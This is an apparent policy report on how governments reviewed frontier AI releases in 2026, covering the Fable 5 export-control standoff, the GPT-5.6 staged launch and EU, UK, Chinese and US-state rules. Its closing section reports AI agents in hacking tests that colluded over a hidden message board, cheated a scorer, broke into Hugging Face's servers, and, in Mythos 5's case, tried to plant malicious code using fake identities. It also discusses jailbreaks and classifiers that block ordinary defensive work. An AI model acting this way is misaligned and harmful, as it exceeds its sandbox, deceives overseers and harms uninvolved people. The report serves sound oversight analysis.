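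Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials and then with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, the matter came up almost by accident, on a White House call about something else. But a source told Cai and Haslett (*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, 2026) that Amazon was answering a request for feedback from the administration. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not just Anthropic's, were a concern.

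On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model. Cai and Haslett report that Bessent called this a "bad decision". At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Both were offline by 10 p.m.

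Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline although it had stronger safeguards. This difference makes some sense because the government knew who the Mythos 5 users were. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

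### Why a bar on foreign nationals shut out everyone

Export controls limit what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department can privately send one company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular product. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) mentions letters to Nvidia as recently as 2025.

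The controls on Anthropic also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The ban therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

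Export controls can stop a release quickly, but they regulate who receives a technology, and the government was objecting to what Fable 5 would do for anyone who got past its safeguards. A company that knew its users' nationalities could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the jailbreak.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on products that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used this regulation to require a licence for people from every foreign country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

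It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as receiving an export. A person who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which the department has treated as a service outside the export rules. The department took a similar view of remote access to software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

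The government could reply that access to a model slowly transfers its technology. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities by asking huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code.

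Lawyers disagreed about whether the letter would hold up in court. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework was at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled information. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

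### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government did not publish Lutnick's letter. Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Much of the technical record therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor.

The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A White House official said the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". Amazon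 said publicly only that governments sometimes ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

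If this is right, attackers could still get almost everything in Amazon's report elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* notes that, by all accounts, the abilities in the report were not cutting-edge. But Anthropic's comparison covers only the examples Amazon had found. A demonstration shows only the minimum that a jailbreak can unlock, and a determined attacker might have used the same method to find harder flaws. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic said that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The officials who claimed that the method unlocked everything gave no public evidence.

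According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, which had restricted the model while the original safeguards were in place. But CAISI's public reports were reportedly on hold, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's one-sentence summary.

Anthropic's main technical fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The lack of detail matters because attackers can try again. If 1% of attempts produced something useful and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Monitoring might catch someone who tried that often, which is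 partly why Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked ordinary defensive work.

The new classifier may have added little protection against the flaws in Amazon's report, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. The classifier is more valuable if the technique could also have found flaws that are harder to identify, but Anthropic said it had not.

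The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials complain that the company failed to "honor" the executive order and did not take the matter seriously. Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes. Both sides could be partly right. Officials may have approved the release in good faith and changed their minds after seeing Amazon's report, while Anthropic may have been too quick to dismiss a finding that looked trivial to its experts. Without a published record of the approval, outsiders cannot tell who gave it or on what conditions.

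### Anthropic's promises and the jailbreak scale

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four promises to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to provide staff to help with the tests
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws
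- to set up teams and provide computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. These commitments make it easier for the government to see a model and give advice, but they do not oblige Anthropic to wait for an answer or to hold a model back if the testers object.

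Anthropic also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It argued that developers had no agreed way to decide which findings were urgent, and governments had none to decide when to act. The draft has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
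| Breadth | It works only on narrow targets | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known |

Assessors add up the scores to get an overall level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the final level, for example if there is no quick fix, but they may not lower it.

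Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model to find this flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Every security scanner now detects it, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it today would score zero.

The jailbreak in Amazon's report caused Anthropic's suspension, but by Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models, it would probably also score at or near zero on the scale the company was proposing. It is sensible to ask how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have, but that baseline rises as other companies release stronger models. A jailbreak could score lower each year even though the ability it unlocks is as harmful as before. Anthropic's argument about marginal risk in its safety framework has the same weakness.

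The draft also does not specify who should score a jailbreak or which severity level should lead to a model being taken off the market. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity. On 12 June, the government and Anthropic would probably have given the same jailbreak very different scores for capability gain, and the draft has no procedure for settling such disagreements.

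### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

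The officials made a request rather than issuing a legal order, because reviews under the executive order were voluntary. But Anthropic's models had been offline for almost two weeks, so OpenAI could easily imagine that refusing might lead to a similar outcome. The Information reported that Altman told staff a limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible.

The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration approved customers case by case, and that its criteria were unclear. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared a wider launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives.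 General release followed on 9 July.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Who acted | Commerce secretary, after talks involving the Treasury and White House | Two White House offices, with the commerce secretary involved |
| Authority | Export-control letter | Request, which OpenAI accepted |
| Reported reason | A jailbreak | "Mythos-like" capability |
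| Who had access | At first nobody; from 26 June, more than 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved organisations |
| Duration | 18 days | 13 days |
| What came before the end | A new classifier and promises of cooperation | Technical testing and talks |

The restriction on GPT-5.6 did less damage because customers had not yet built the model into their products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that businesses with Fable 5 in their sales tools or coding systems might face interruptions even if all their users were American. Avoiding such disruption is a strong practical reason to settle objections before a launch. The GPT-5.6 restriction was harder to challenge, though, because OpenAI had agreed to the delay, whereas Anthropic's customer could ask a court to strike down a licence requirement.

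R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the order to Anthropic as the kind of mandatory preclearance that Trump's executive order had disclaimed. That description isn't quite accurate, because Fable 5 was already public when the order came. The release of GPT-5.6 was closer to preclearance in practice, since OpenAI waited for the White House before making the model generally available.

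### What nobody had agreed beforehand

Fable 5 had gone through extensive testing, but the government and Anthropic had apparently not agreed on which result would justify a halt. Anthropic had said openly that people would find some jailbreaks, so if officials considered any jailbreak unacceptable, they should have objected before 9 June. If they considered only serious ones unacceptable, someone needed to define "serious" before Amazon reported its findings, while neither side had a position to defend.

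Officials were also unclear about what would end the suspension. On 12 June, one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change in Anthropic's attitude might be enough. Anthropic could have worked on the safeguards or changed its attitude, but it could not have hardened the government's systems by itself.

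It was also unclear who should judge the evidence. The Treasury secretary, the National Cyber Director and the White House chief of staff took part in the discussions, the NSA saw Amazon's findings, and the commerce secretary signed the letter. It isn't known whether any of them consulted CAISI before the letter went out. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate a problem that could hurt Anthropic. The next warning might come from a direct competitor, and the government would have little time to check it if it acted within a day.

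Anthropic had no obvious way to appeal except by phoning officials and sending staff to Washington. It could apply for licences, but applications would go to the department that had just imposed the requirement. Anthropic wanted the government's power to block releases to be based on a statutory process instead.

Without a standard, the government also could not easily show that it had acted fairly. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. It might have had a good reason to treat Fable 5 differently, such as greater danger if the model's safeguards failed completely. But Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly linked the controls to the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic, which encouraged suspicion that the company was being punished for it. A White House official told Axios that the two matters were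 unrelated.

Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish technical thresholds for AI models, using an existing export category for newly controlled technologies. Developers would then know in advance which abilities might require a licence. They would still need to know how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts, because Fable 5's underlying ability was already known when officials approved or at least tolerated its launch.

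## What do the European Union, Britain, China and US states ask for?

An American developer that releases a model worldwide has to deal with foreign governments and US states as well as the federal government. The European Union (EU) asks for a confidential report by the day of release, and since August 2026 it has been able to take a model off its market. Britain tests models before release but has no legal right to do so. California requires developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, and New York will soon do the same. Of these governments, only China requires official clearance before a company opens a service to the public, and its tests mostly cover the content of the model's answers.

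### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in President Biden's order of 2023. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The notice can fall due during training, so the Commission may hear about a model months before its release.

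The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists four risks that the most advanced developers must address: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter requires the developer to write a Model Report that describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the developer thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The report must also include any available reports from independent outside evaluators.

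The developer gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report on that day and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office might not see the full report until three weeks after the public gets the model. Because the code sets no waiting period, even a company that sends the full report on time could do so on launch day.

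The Commission's strongest powers apply afterwards. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists them by article. The AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also order a company to withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

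Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this power may matter little in practice. Article 92 is meant for investigations, when the documents don't settle whether a company has complied or when officials suspect a systemic risk. The Act doesn't require the company to delay its launch until the evaluation is over, and a research exemption may put some unreleased models out of the Commission's reach.

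Staffing also limits what the Commission can do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it could hardly examine every major release in depth. It also has to find out when something has gone wrong. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

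### Britain

Britain, by contrast, has plenty of testers but no powers. The AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It tells job applicants that they will have "priority access to top models". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with tests that found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and with attracting skilled people even though companies pay more.

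Because the testing is voluntary, the developer decides whether to share a model and how to respond to AISI's findings. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and government testers disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any legal right to see models or power to restrict or halt their deployment.

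A new law could formally close both gaps. But the committee also pointed out that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond the reach of British law. Britain could probably enforce a right of access only by threatening to keep a company out of its market, a weaker threat than the EU's because the British market is smaller.

### The dispute over who tests first

Britain's access to new AI models proved fragile at the start of September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. According to Anthropic's announcement, the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

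Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico on 24 September that this was because the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, and that the administration had followed this policy with every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

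This makes some sense, because every extra organisation that holds an unreleased hacking model is another place it could be stolen from, and the US government wants to repair its own systems first. But AISI tested the safeguards of Fable 5 before the model launched in June, so if the policy already existed then, it did not stop AISI from testing before release. Leaving AISI out also deprived the US of a second opinion from one of the few public bodies able to give one.

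On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed the request, and that developers could again give AISI early access without repercussions from the administration (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and says that the reversal covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher calls the original instruction an order, while Politico's sources called it a request, though the difference may have mattered little to Anthropic, given what had happened to its models in June.

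The reversal seems to have been real, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November. But neither government has published terms, so outsiders don't know whether American agencies still test models first, or how long AISI might have to wait. The US government could make the same request again before the next important release, and AISI would have no legal way to oppose it.

### China

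China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every public chatbot.

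The provider first tests its own service, then gives the CAC's provincial office its assessment report, terms of service, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials review these documents and can try out the model before the national office makes the final decision. The procedure works as an approval because the service cannot properly open without it, although its Chinese name means filing or registration. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so the procedure doesn't stop most large developers from launching products. It may still lead them to change those products considerably before submitting them.

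The detailed tests come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document of February 2024 that led to a national standard the following year. It names 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The main pass marks in the 2024 document were:

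| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last row prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. The pass marks make sense for offensive or politically unwelcome content, where regulators can tolerate occasional failures. They would be far too low for testing whether a model helps with weapons, since it could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass.

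None of these pass marks measures whether a model can break into a network. This omission matters more as Chinese models improve. The AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Chinese officials may test for hacking ability in private, but a developer could apparently meet the published standard without anyone testing its model for this ability.

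The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exempts internal use and, it seems, putting a model's weights online for users abroad. That is a large gap for other countries, where people are more likely to use Chinese AI through downloaded weights than through a Chinese chatbot. The Measures hardly affect American developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

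### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it.

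Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

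The definition of such an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if someone dies or is injured. The break-in at Hugging Face, one of the most serious AI incidents of the year, might therefore not have counted.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a release. Its predecessor, SB 1047, went further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. FPF's *California's SB 53* notes that the new law dropped the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Critics had called that requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, and they were surely right about weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

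New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It also requires published frameworks, but gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had praised it as stronger than California's law because it barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amendments that Hochul negotiated removed this ban and brought the text much closer to SB 53, leaving companies with duties to publish and report.

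*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers led by Scott Singer, defends this approach. It argues that because AI changes so fast, governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies check their claims.

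The report finds that much depends on choices California has yet to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The "trust" part of the law already works, but most of the verification is still to come. Illinois will start to provide some with its yearly audits.

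Several contributors to the report have since joined organizations with a stake in the subject. One of the writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The findings are fairly critical of the law's current state, and these moves don't discredit them, but a group with other ties might have questioned more closely whether companies should write their own rules.

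### One release date and several reviewers

| | What the developer provides | When | To whom | Can anyone stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | The model, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Federal agencies | Not under the executive order |
| EU | Notice of a large model; Model Report | Notice within two weeks of the threshold; report by release | AI Office | Not routinely, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
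| Britain | The model, if the developer agrees | Before release | AISI | No |
| China | Assessment report, keywords, test questions | Before a public service opens | CAC | Yes, by refusing registration |
| California | Framework and release report; incident reports | By release; within 15 days | The public; Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Framework; incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | The public; the state | No |

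Each of these demands is manageable on its own, but they are difficult to meet together because they all depend on a single release date. Suppose an American company wants to release a model on 1 March and give it to trusted partners two weeks earlier, on 15 February. For a full 30-day review, US agencies need the model by 16 January. If AISI has to wait for them to finish, it gets the model on 15 February and has two weeks to test it before release. If the two governments test at the same time, AISI has more than six weeks.

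The order also matters because a late test can lead to changes in a model that others have already examined. Suppose AISI finds a serious weakness on 22 February and the company retrains the model to remove it. The US agencies will have examined a version that the company won't release, and the company will have a week to rewrite its reports for the EU and California, which must describe the version that goes on sale. Parallel testing would reveal such problems earlier, while everyone still has time to examine the repaired model.

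Different secrecy rules make coordination harder. The threshold in the US review is classified. The EU code allows redactions in a Model Report only where national security law requires them, so an American company might have to leave out the NSA's findings. Those findings could be the most important evidence about the model's hacking ability. California lets companies withhold details from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe what they removed and why. A company could easily comply with all these rules while each government sees a different part of the evidence.

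Incident reporting is easier, because a company can work to the shortest deadline and send every authority the same facts. President Trump's AI task force also said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times.

### Could one government accept another's tests?

Governments have shared this work before. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and AISI jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries, including France and Japan, now have similar bodies. Non-profit groups around the world also use AISI's evaluation tools, and having tools in common makes it much easier to judge someone else's results.

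It would help if governments relied on each other's findings of danger at once, but accepted a finding of safety only with a full account of the method. A model's success in a test is much stronger evidence that it has a capability than failure is evidence that it lacks it.

They would also need to trust the tester. The American body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This may only be meant to improve coordination, but a foreign government might wonder whether a favourable result reflected the evidence or the administration's wish to promote American companies. AISI raises a similar but milder doubt because it relies on developers' goodwill, and a tester that embarrasses a developer may not get its next model.

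A country that shares a model without safeguards also takes a risk. In September 2026, Narayan told Parliament about AI agents that had acted beyond what their operators intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). AISI itself had reported one of these cases. The US government could reasonably ask how AISI contains its tests before agreeing to share the most dangerous models.

Governments can also recognise each other's test results only where they are asking the same question. The US, Britain and the EU all want to know about cyberattacks, so they could share those results. China's content tests would be of very little use to them, and the CAC is unlikely to accept an American judgement about core socialist values. Even allies might accept the same test result but make different decisions. Britain might agree with every American measurement and still want its hospitals to have more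 time to repair their systems.

Some sharing wouldn't need a treaty. A developer can already include AISI's report in its EU Model Report, and the code requires it to if the report counts as an independent outside evaluation. That would help a unit of 36 people. SB 53 goes further on incident reporting by allowing California to designate a federal rule at least as strict as its own, which companies could then follow instead. No government covered here has a similar provision for tests before release.

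## Which dangers does a check before public release miss?

Most of the reviews described so far happen shortly before a company offers a model to outsiders. But a model can do harm earlier, while the company is testing it or using it for its own work. If the company publishes the weights, nobody can take the model back when a later test finds a problem. A company can also change a model after the review, for example by giving it new tools or loosening its filters.

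### Two tests that reached real targets

In July 2026, OpenAI gave AI agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attacking agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

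Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to exercises that may have had no solution. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows they expected the automatic scorer to reject it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer.

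METR had unusually good access, with some limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' work. This was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope.

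On 11 July, two days after GPT-5.6 went on general release with White House clearance, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. Officials would have learned nothing about the internal model even from a perfect test of GPT-5.6.

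OpenAI missed several warnings. One of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents then overloaded a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, before its security leaders understood what the message board meant. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

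AISI had its own incident later that month, during a hacking test that it ran 122 times with seven models (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem on 28 July, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

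AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what a capable attacker could do. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that they seemed to have no permitted solution, although agents misbehaved in some runs without this error. When AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it treated its targets as fictional.

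Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to invited organisations, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out. An earlier release review would therefore not have prevented this incident unless it had also set rules for later testing. These were not the only two cases. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions, after someone misconfigured an outside company's test environment (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

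Testers can monitor a model and restrict its network access even when its refusals are switched off. OpenAI had not run its usual monitors on the July tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with this incident in mind, and they might do less well against an unfamiliar attack. The company now requires monitoring for any test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false.

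### Stronger models inside the companies

Companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work. In early 2026, the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to METR figures cited in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-month lead makes the internal models' horizons about 1.5 times as long as the public models'. The lead may have grown since. By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

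For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, it concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. This conclusion covers only a minimal deployment, and starting one is much easier than keeping it running once people look for it. But METR reached this conclusion before the July incidents, in which hundreds of agents cooperated for days before anyone stopped them.

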